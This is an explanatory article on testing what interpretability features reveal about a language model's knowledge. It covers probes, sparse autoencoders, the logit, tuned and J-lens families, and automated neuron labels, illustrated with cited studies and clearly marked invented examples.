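# Testing what interpretability features reveal about a language model's knowledge by predicting its outputs

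## What a feature is and three things its activity might show

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word-piece in its vocabulary is to come next. Its developers choose the training data and procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network applies. Training leaves those rules spread over billions of numbers whose meaning is not obvious. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers do. They look inside models for patterns that seem to stand for concepts, such as a country, a grammatical category, or the truth of a sentence, and call these patterns features.

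Researchers can fairly easily find something inside a model that looks like a concept, but it is much harder to say what it shows. One way to check is to predict the model's outputs. If a feature reflects something the model knows, a person who sees only the feature's activity should be able to forecast some of those outputs, such as the next word or whether an answer will be right. A good forecast is useful in itself, but concluding from it that the model knows something takes several steps that are easy to confuse with each other.

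### From text to next-word probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates how a transformer works with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. These lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the position of "in" receives information from "New", "Orleans" and "is". A small conventional network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then transforms the numbers at each position separately.

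Both components work by addition. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer ℓ computes

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

if one leaves out a rescaling step. The running vector h is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to, and its value at one layer and one text position is an activation. At the top of the stack a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary item, and a standard function (softmax) converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In a good model "Louisiana" gets a high probability here and "aardvark" a very low one. To produce longer text, the system picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and runs again.

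Everything that affects the next word must therefore reach that last vector. Anyone with the model's weights can record or overwrite every number computed along the way, which is far more access than neuroscientists have to a brain.

### Neurons, probe directions and SAE features

The oldest candidate for a feature is the single neuron, one coordinate in a layer. Researchers run many texts through the model, collect those on which the neuron's value is highest, and look for what they have in common. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron whose value is large wherever the word "blue" appears and near zero elsewhere. Raising that value by hand also shifts the output towards blue things. Many neurons instead respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions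 that are nearly at right angles, so that each neuron takes part in many features. This remains a hypothesis, and Lecomte and colleagues, whose result the survey cites, showed that neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when the model has enough dimensions for all its features.

A probe starts with a concept that the researcher has already chosen. For example, the researcher might record the model's activation for each of a few thousand sentences, half with a plural subject and half with a singular one, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation, w has one weight for each coordinate, and b is a constant. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the chosen concept is its label. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives the standard interpretation of a successful probe, that the model has learned information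 relevant to the property, and adds that the score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model.

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, find features first and names later. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation h as a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from it:

z = σ(W₁h + b), ĥ = W₂z

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training makes ĥ resemble h while penalising the total size of z, so only a few entries are active on any one input. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, and the matching entry of z gives its strength. Nothing in this procedure attaches a word to anything. A person, or more often another language model, reads the texts that activate the feature most and proposes a short description. The label "France" on an SAE feature is thus a guess from a sample of texts, usually the most extreme ones. The dictionary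 is not unique either: Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that individual features can change from one SAE training run to the next while the broader subspaces they occupy stay put. (There are also lenses, such as the J-lens, which turn an activation directly into a ranked list of words.)

Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a feature's activity must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. Researchers often use the term more loosely, for any direction or unit they associate with a concept. The looser usage is useful because it leaves causal relevance open to test.

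### An invented example: the "France" feature

To argue from a feature to knowledge, a researcher reasons that because the feature is active, the model should produce a certain output, and that the model therefore holds a certain piece of knowledge. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an interpretability software library, states the ideal for the predictive part: if users can predict the concept activations from the input, and the output from those activations, they can simulate the model. Going from simulating the model to crediting it with knowledge takes a further step.

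Suppose researchers have an SAE feature labeled "France" and run 200 prompts that ask for a city's name. All the numbers here are invented.

| Invented data | Output "Paris" | Any other output |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active (100 prompts) | 90 | 10 |
| Feature inactive (100 prompts) | 10 | 90 |

Someone who forecasts "Paris" whenever the feature is active, and something else whenever it is not, gets 180 of 200 prompts right. This looks like a strong result, since always making the same forecast would get 100 right.

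Now suppose a second forecaster, who has never looked inside the model, forecasts "Paris" whenever the prompt contains the word "France". If this rule picks out the same 100 prompts, it also scores 180. The feature's success then gives no reason to think that looking inside the model revealed anything the prompt did not. The feature may only detect the word "France", while another part of the network links France to Paris. The model may well still use the feature to get from "France" to "Paris", but a forecast can't settle whether it does.

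*Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much an activation adds to a baseline by comparing a predictor that sees only the baseline with one that sees both. In the invented data the gain is zero. To find a gain, researchers would need prompts in which the word appears without the concept, or the concept without the word. "The country governed from the Élysée Palace" refers to France without naming it, while a question about the birthplace of the novelist Anatole France contains the name but doesn't ask about the country. A feature that sorted such cases correctly would beat the word rule, though perhaps not a stronger text-based baseline, such as a second language model given the prompt. In a real example reported by Barez and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for reading activations gave AI agents no advantage over transcripts alone at predicting how a model would behave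 under changed conditions.

Feature activity usually comes in degrees, so a forecaster has to choose a cut-off. The AUC-ROC is a common score that avoids this choice. It is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the feature's strength is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 on three prompts where the model outputs "Paris", and 0.5 and 0.2 on two where it does not. The positive case has the higher value in five of the six positive–negative pairs (0.4 is below 0.5), so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The table above, where the feature is either on or off, gives 10,000 pairs. Of these, 8,100 are in the right order, 1,800 are ties and 100 are in the wrong order, so the AUC-ROC is 0.90. Because the AUC-ROC depends only on order, a feature can score 1 even if its raw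 values are useless as probabilities. A high score also doesn't explain why the ranking works.

### Decodable, used, expressed

A successful forecast might support any of three claims about a piece of information. The information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations, used if changing it changes the output, and expressed if the model states it when asked. Hu and colleagues stress the difference between decodable and used information with an example from neuroscience. Experimenters can decode the category of an object a person sees from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

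Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found an unusually clear example of the difference between what can be decoded from a language model and what the model uses. They trained tiny two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed one. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, and on harder versions of the task its readings correlated with the true depth at about 0.67. Erasing the depth directions from those models did not lower their accuracy. Blocking one attention link, from a closing bracket to its matching opener, lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. Further interventions within the attention computation suggest that the same geometry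 helps determine where attention goes. The safest conclusion is that the erased directions were unnecessary at the point where the probe found them, though the model may still use depth in another way.

Larger models show something similar. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes can decode whether an answer is correct even from places in the network where steering (adding a direction to the activations) has no effect. Conversely, a failed probe is poor evidence that a component does nothing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects and found that swapping the activations of certain middle-layer tokens flipped the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations.

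The results of interventions can also be ambiguous. When researchers disable an attention head, later components can partly compensate, so a small effect may understate the head's usual contribution. A large effect shows that the component matters, but not what it does. Hu and colleagues describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role.

A model can fail to report a state that a classifier can decode from its activations. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments that added a direction for "pain" to the activations of a Llama model and a Qwen model and then asked about the model's state. A classifier could tell the experimental conditions apart right up to the last layer, but the answers did not name the state. In Llama, the log-probability of the "pain" option changed by only −0.01, while the same procedure almost tripled the probability of the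 matching option for "joy" and raised it about ninefold for "ocean". The study kept no separate last-layer decoding figure for pain, so the evidence that pain itself could be decoded there is somewhat less direct.

Whether a model expresses something also depends on how it is asked. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models definitions and asked for the word. Each model failed on 15 to 29% of the English items, never producing the word in 21 attempts. Yet the models picked most of these words correctly when given four options. One model answered "isolationism" 21 times to a definition of "unilateralism", then gave the right word in all 20 samples once it had the first letter. Across the English failures, giving the correct first letter raised the rate of producing the word by 50 percentage points over a plain retry. Xia and colleagues concede that they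 cannot tell whether the models retrieved a stored word or searched for one that fit the hint. Even so, a single failure to answer is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

### When an internal state represents something

Philosophers worked on a version of this problem long before language models existed. Smoke carries information about fire, and thermometers carry information about temperature; *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses these stock examples to explain why probes seem relevant to representation. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were only carrying information, a representation could never be wrong.

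Harding (2023) therefore proposes stricter criteria in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. By these criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding devises an experiment to test each condition.

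A probe can succeed only if the activations h carry information about the property Z that it predicts. That information is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), the uncertainty about Z minus what remains once h is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy cannot fall below H(Z|h), so h must carry at least H(Z) minus that cross-entropy in information about Z.

To test whether the model uses information about a property, the experimenter changes the activation so that every plausible probe for that property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give roughly the same readings. The output must then get worse in the way one would expect from losing that information. For example, a model might have to continue "the man with the children" with a verb. If it gives "is" 99% and "are" 1% before the change and 50% each afterwards, it was using information about whether the subject is singular or plural.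 If it switches to "was" at 99%, the output may be worse, but that is no evidence that it was using this information.

Testing for misrepresentation requires the reverse operation, which is to correct the activation and see whether the output improves. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, supposedly because its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. Pushing the activation towards "noun" should then raise the probability that the model accepts the sentence. The same test would work if the invented "France" feature fired on a question about Belgium and the model output "Paris". If lowering the feature changed the answer to "Brussels", the feature was misrepresenting the country, and this result would give some support for its label that the 180 correct forecasts could not.

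*Representation in large language models* (2025) criticizes these criteria. It drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. It also objects to tying representation to a task, because the resulting claims are less general. The second objection is reasonable if the aim is a theory of what models represent. For testing predictions, though, tying representation to a task is probably safer, because the evidence always comes from particular prompts and generality has to be established separately.

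### From representation to belief

A belief is a representation whose function is to mark something as true and guide what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like state in a language model, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy requires the decoded readings to be mostly true on questions the model ought to get right. Coherence requires them to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is reworded. Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Use, the fourth standard, is close to Harding's condition but harder to test, because a system's beliefs can affect almost any output and nobody has a full account of how.

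The standards were a response to the failure of earlier probes. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, with impressive accuracy, but their datasets contained "Paris is the capital of France" and no sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, which is about chance. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, as many properties do, such as being easy to verify online. Testing for coherence alone doesn't solve this, because "most Westerners believe this" is also a fairly coherent property. Later probes generalise better but may have the same problem. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its own truth probes, which transfer well to other datasets, may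 track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

Researchers can also apply the standards too generously. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) judges that its classifiers seem to satisfy accuracy and use, citing their performance on held-out data, their stability when the models are told to deceive, and their ability to catch lies. These results support accuracy much better than use, because none of them comes from changing an activation.

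Interpretationists, a rival school, would skip the search inside the model. They hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests the predictive part of this idea on decision problems, and finds that the probabilities a model states in words are fairly good measurements of belief, especially in highly capable models. For an interpretationist, successful prediction is nearly enough to show that a model has a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because they think its behaviour is too limited a basis for identifying stable beliefs. How much a feature-based prediction can prove depends on which view one accepts, and experiments alone will not decide between them.

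### Why "knows" is the strongest claim

Researchers in language processing have often used "knows" in a weak sense. In an influential test by Petroni and colleagues, a model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares that practice with five definitions from philosophy and finds it inadequate. A model might complete that sentence with "Berlin" but answer "Hamburg" when the wording changes.

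The definitions differ in what they add to a correct answer. One requires a true belief that fits with everything else the system believes, including whatever follows from it. A more practical version limits this to relevant consequences. For example, a model that places the footballer Lionel Messi at Inter Miami should also place his home in Miami. A third definition requires a justification, and a fourth requires that the belief arise from a process aimed at truth. A fifth treats knowledge as basic, so it can't be broken down into parts. In a language model, this might correspond to a separate store of known propositions, though Fierro and colleagues knew of no one who had found one. In their survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two professions preferred different definitions, so a claim that a model "knows" something may mean different things to different readers.

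Showing that information is decodable, used or expressed is not enough to show that a model knows it under these definitions. Depth could be decoded from the bracket models, but their accuracy did not depend on it. A model can use false information, as in the Belgium case, and knowledge has to be true. A model can also express "Paris" because the word often follows "France" in its training text, and so may give the same answer when asked for France's capital, its largest city or the host of the next trade fair. Even if a feature passed every test so far on the question of France's capital, the model might still get the consequences wrong, such as which government sits in Paris or which country a traveller leaves on the train from Paris to Brussels.

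Luck is the hardest thing to rule out from a model's outputs alone, since a lucky guess and a remembered fact can look the same. Access to the model's internals might help. Fierro and colleagues point to early attempts to separate the mechanism a model uses to recall a fact from the one it uses to guess. A feature that reliably distinguished recall from guessing would be more direct evidence about knowledge than one that tracks the topic of the prompt.

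## Reading a predicted word from an activation

Someone labeled the hypothetical "France" feature by reading the texts that activated it. A lens instead turns an activation into a ranked list of words without anyone having to guess a label, and that list can be used directly as a prediction. If "Paris" ranks first, the model should be about to write "Paris", or at least be more likely to write it later. Lenses differ mainly in what they substitute for the layers between the activation and the output.

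### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A language model's output matrix, W_U, normally converts the last residual-stream vector into word scores (logits). The logit lens applies W_U to the vector from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The blog post *interpreting GPT* introduced the method and used it on GPT-2. The method can work because each layer only adds to the residual-stream vector, so late in the network the vector is already close to its final value. It also assumes that a direction stands for the same thing at every layer.

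Suppose that assumption fails in a toy model with two residual stream coordinates and a three-word vocabulary. The output matrix scores "spider" by the first coordinate, "eight" by the second, and "moss" by minus the first. The prompt is "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", and halfway through the network the activation is h = (−2, 1). The logit lens gives "spider" −2, "eight" 1 and "moss" 2, so "moss" comes first even though the prompt has nothing to do with moss. This happens because the model's middle layers store "spider" as a negative first coordinate, and the later layers flip the sign.

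The logit lens gives nonsense readings on real models too. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried it on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a question whose answer is "red" and whose intermediate step is "Mars". Both words appeared in the upper layers, but below layer 58 (they number layers by percentage of the model's depth) the top readings were fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Still, the assumption may be less wrong than these readings suggest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved the outputs of individual neurons to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

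The tuned lens corrects for changes between layers by fitting a map for each layer. Researchers keep the model fixed and train a matrix A and an offset b so that applying W_U to Ah + b gives word probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) tested the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters and found it more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens.

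A good fit doesn't guarantee that the lens is responding to the activation. In the toy model, leaving h unchanged and adding b = (2, 2) gives (0, 3), which correctly puts "eight" first, but the same offset would push every other activation towards "eight" as well. Gurnee and colleagues found this problem in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing there, and without the offset its readings were nearly the same as the logit lens's. Its advantage in predicting the output at those depths came from a constant that doesn't depend on the input.

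### The J-lens and the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues derive their own map from cause and effect inside the model. Suppose one adds a small nudge to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The final-layer vector shifts at that position and at every later position t′. For a small enough nudge the shift is proportional to it, and the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, holds the constants of proportion. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average of these matrices:

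J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

The average runs over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. This gives one fixed matrix per layer. To read an activation, one multiplies it by that matrix and then carries out the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ)h))

where norm is the model's own rescaling step. For Sonnet 4.5 the researchers actually stopped one layer short of the end, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings.

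Without averaging, a Jacobian from a single prompt would mix two things, namely the model's general readiness to say a word and whatever this particular prompt does with the concept. Consider two prompts for the toy model, both about the spider. One asks for the number of legs and the other for the animal's name. Let their Jacobians be

J₁ = [0 1; −1 1] and J₂ = [−2 1; 0 1]

with a semicolon between rows. Then J₁h = (1, 3), which favours "eight", and J₂h = (5, 1), which favours "spider". The average matrix is [−1 1; −0.5 1], and multiplying it by h gives (3, 2).

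| Invented scores for h = (−2, 1) | spider | eight | moss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Tuned lens with b = (2, 2) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Jacobian from the "legs" prompt alone | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Jacobian from the "name" prompt alone | 5 | 1 | −5 |
| J-lens (average of the two) | 3 | 2 | −3 |

Without the rescaling step, softmax turns the last row into about 73% for "spider", 27% for "eight" and almost nothing for "moss". The J-lens therefore puts "spider" first even on the "legs" prompt, where the correct output is "eight". Its top word is the one h tends to make the model output across contexts, which can differ from the next word.

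Each word has a J-lens vector, which is its row in the matrix W_U J(ℓ). Here the vector for "spider" is (−1, 1) and the vector for "eight" is (−0.5, 1). A word's score is the dot product of its vector with h. If weights can be negative, any activation in the plane is a weighted sum of these two vectors. For example, h is 3 times the "spider" vector minus 2 times the "eight" vector. A weight of −2 on "eight" is hard to interpret, and in a real model so many combinations would produce h that no single one means much.

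The J-space excludes such combinations. It contains only activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors (usually at most 25) with nonnegative weights. If the toy model allows only one vector, the J-space point nearest to h is (−1.5, 1.5), which is 1.5 times the "spider" vector. The remainder, (−0.5, −0.5), lies outside the J-space.

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, and most SAE features also fall outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues counted the features that point towards a small set of J-lens words, excluding those that only trigger the next token. The counted features peaked at about 15% of the dictionary. The others included features for the first digit of a page range in a citation and for section headers in academic papers. A model needs such features to write correct text, but there is little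 reason for it to name them.

### Comparing the lens ranking with the model's answer

The first test of the J-lens used 14 categories, such as sports, countries and animals. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a given category and then name it in one word. They applied the lens at the last position before the name, which was a colon in the sports example. "Soccer" ranked high there at a late layer, and the model then answered "Soccer".

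One matching word could be luck, so they ranked ten candidate answers in each category twice, once by J-lens score and once by the model's own score for each candidate as the next word. They compared the two rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n items without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If two rankings of five sports differ only by a swap of two neighbours, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

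The correlations were typically high and rose with depth across the three layers the researchers compared. Some rise is expected, because the lens has less computation to approximate when a layer is closer to the output. Similarly, the lens's accuracy at predicting ordinary next words is near zero in the early layers, rises slowly through the middle layers and jumps in the last few.

The J-lens is built from effects on output words, so we would expect its rankings to bear some relation to the words the model produces, as Gurnee and colleagues note. The result is best read as a check that the averaging and the linear approximation have not destroyed that relation.

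Word frequency is another possible contributor. "Soccer" is a commoner word than "lacrosse" and may score higher in both rankings whatever the model has picked. In GPT-2, *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* found that an offset which enters both the logit lens and the J-lens correlates at 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. Comparing candidates within a category removes the influence of the topic, but it doesn't remove this one. A forecaster who always ranked sports by popularity would be a useful baseline, and the lens would have to beat it on the occasions when the model names something unusual. (Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", which changed the answer to "Rugby". That is evidence of a different kind.)

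### Why the best forecaster can miss the intermediate steps

Readings that match neither the prompt nor the next word are more interesting because they are harder to explain by how the J-lens is constructed. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top J-lens word across a range of layers was "orange". In the final layers it was "edly", the rest of the word. Target concepts almost never appeared in the readings when the model wasn't told to concentrate on something.

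Arithmetic gives a cleaner case because the steps have a known order. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the J-lens readings, 21 first ranked first at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. A reader could calculate 21 and 42 from the prompt alone, but that wouldn't show that the model computes them one after the other, or at what depth.

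A tuned lens would probably miss this sequence, because it is trained to give the final answer as early as possible. On the question that leads through "Mars" to "red", the top J-lens readings went from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as depth increased, whereas the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. Early activations often contain enough clues to predict what sort of word the model will output, and a fitted map can use them even if the model hasn't reached that word yet. "Mars" sometimes appeared lower in the tuned lens's list.

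To compare the lenses more systematically, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six kinds of prompt for which they knew an intermediate concept in advance: two-step questions, arithmetic problems that depend on the order of operations, misspelled words, rhyming couplets, prompts in other languages, and passages that evoke a concept without naming it. They counted a concept as recovered if it appeared among a lens's top k words at any layer, and combined the results over a range of values of k.

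The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the two-step questions and the evocative passages, and substantial on the rest. The tuned lens scored lowest and recovered almost nothing from the couplets and the evocative passages. In those two sets, the researchers read the activation at a line break or a full stop, where the next word reveals little about what the lenses were meant to recover. When they instead scored the lenses on agreement with the model's next-word probabilities, the tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worst through most of the network, behind the logit lens.

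Which lens is better depends on the purpose. A tuned lens is better for predicting the next word from an activation halfway through the model, and the J-lens is better for finding out how the model gets to that word. However, the evidence for the J-lens comes from prompts where the researchers already knew which concept to look for, and a reading is harder to judge when nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

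### What a J-lens reading leaves out

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only name concepts that have a single-token name. Gurnee and colleagues found "blackmail" in the readings only as "black" and "ext", and "photosynthesis" only as "phot". As a partial remedy they built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to it without using it, and the researchers averaged the activations at the ends of those passages to get μ_w. The word's vector is then

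t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. On 126 prompts with intermediate concepts one to four tokens long, the J-lens did much worse as the words got longer, while the template lens held roughly steady. However, the template lens learns which activations go with a word instead of measuring their effects, and like the tuned lens it sometimes jumps to the final answer too early.

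Even a list of the right words doesn't show how the words are related. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model that is computing how many legs a spider has, or from one that is processing text about eight spiders.

The linear approximation also loses information. A Jacobian describes the effect of a small nudge, but the lens multiplies it by the entire activation. This is like estimating a road's height a kilometre ahead from the slope underfoot. Averaging can also hide effects, because if a direction makes a word more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, the effects can cancel and give the word a score near zero. Gurnee and colleagues also report readings from the middle layers that they can't make sense of, and they don't know whether the lens, the vocabulary or their own understanding is at fault.

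For these reasons, a word's absence from the readings is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. It predicted a word in the correct tense, but "past" never appeared in the J-lens readings. "Past" did appear when the researchers asked the model when the passage's events took place, though the model was using the tense in both cases.

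### Attempts to build a better lens

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, J-lens readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues considered two explanations but did not settle on either. The early layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, or they may hold something it could, but in a form the J-lens misses. *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* argues for the second explanation. Computing a Jacobian involves working backwards from the output through every layer, and small errors can build up along the way, so they should affect the earliest layers most. The R-lens simplifies this backward calculation in three ways. It treats the rescaling factors in the residual stream as constants, does the same for the nonlinear part of each MLP's activation function, and splits credit evenly wherever the MLP multiplies two quantities. It does not change the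 model's forward computation.

The comparison measured how often a known concept appeared among each lens's top ten words, averaged over layers. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models of the two architectures tested, but it beat the J-lens in all the others. Its margin grew with model size and was widest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the J-lens did not show it until layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000.

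These examples show that a lens can put some of the content of early layers into words. They are weaker evidence that the model is already reasoning about Japan or Italy, because the earliest layers mostly encode the current word, and "Italy" is an obvious association with "Verona". A follow-up test on 30 two-step questions supports the reasoning interpretation. Removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept from only the first half of the layers hurt accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction did, in all but two of the smaller models.

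Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduce the J++ lens to address a weakness of the J-lens, which gives every text position equal weight in its average even though some positions have very noisy Jacobians. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster and combine these with learned weights, which in practice mostly exclude the clusters that give poor readings. They also adopt the R-lens's backward calculation and filter out spurious words. The J++ lens still has one matrix per layer, and in their tests it recovers intermediate concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens.

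Removing what looks like noise could also remove real content that people fail to recognise, and the readings would still become easier to understand. Testing whether a lens recovers known concepts is a partial safeguard, because a lens can't pass that test merely by producing sensible words.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Gurnee and colleagues give full credit if a concept appears at a single layer, while the R-lens tests average over all layers, so a lens that shows "Mars" clearly but at only a few layers would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. A shared benchmark would help, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a guide to the many lens variants, recommends WorkspaceBench and its account of the tasks that such lenses should do well on.

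Attempts to reproduce the J-lens results have had mixed success. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The failed replication used the far smaller GPT-2 and found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. At the first of these layers, the logit lens had a rank score of 43 and the J-lens had 2,759, where lower is better. Correcting for the offset that tracks word frequency worsened the scores to 910 and 40,992, but the logit lens still did better. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large models and leave open whether small ones have a J-space at all, so the failure may be due as much to GPT-2 as to the lens.

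## Testing whether a feature's label predicts what the model says

Unlike a lens reading, the label of an SAE feature or a neuron usually comes from the texts that strongly activate it. Such a label describes what activates the feature. To predict the model's output, a researcher has to know what the feature does once it is active, which can be quite different.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it pushes the model towards the concept of war. Phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two topics, but someone who knew only what makes the feature fire would expect amplification to produce more text about business.

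The architecture allows such mismatches. An MLP neuron computes its activation a from the residual stream with one set of weights, then adds a·w back to the stream, where w is a separate fixed vector. SAE features are similar, since W₁ determines when a feature is active and W₂ holds the direction it contributes. The input that activates a neuron or feature and the direction it adds need not concern the same concept. Because the model has to predict the next word from the text so far, a useful feature will often connect two different concepts, as when "France" leads to "Paris".

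### Scoring a label on the inputs

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They scored each label by simulation, in which GPT-4 received the label and some text and guessed the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. For example, an invented neuron labeled "boats" might have activations of 0, 4, 0, 8 and 0 on the five words of "We rowed a canoe ashore". If GPT-4 guesses 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, the correlation is 0.875. The label scores well even though GPT-4 guessed no activation on "rowed", because the largest activation affects the correlation most.

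About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, reached a score of 0.8, and even these scores can be misleading. Huang, Geiger and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) that each score was based on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five drawn at random. They imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the score drops only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

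Simulation is also slow, because it needs a guess for every token. Detection scoring, a later method, needs less computation because a judge model reads the label and a passage and predicts only whether the feature fires anywhere in that passage. Another approach is to generate text from the label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A label passed if the feature's peak activation per sentence was higher on average for the first five. This test is lenient, since a label passes however small the difference, and they acknowledge that a pass-or-fail threshold may oversimplify how features behave.

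The results of all these tests depend heavily on the choice of negative examples. Random passages are easy negatives for most labels. If a feature responds to a pattern found in the word "coffee" and in a few rarer words, a judge given the label "coffee" will do very well on random text, because the rarer words seldom appear there. To expose the error, someone has to think of the rarer words or search for them.

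### An audit of GPT-4's most confident labels

Huang and colleagues built their own test sets for 300 of the neurons that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and placed each in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fires, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered them. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the strings that fit its label (precision), and the label fit 50% of the strings on which the neuron fired (recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56. Random pairings of labels and neurons scored zero, so the labels do contain information about the neurons.

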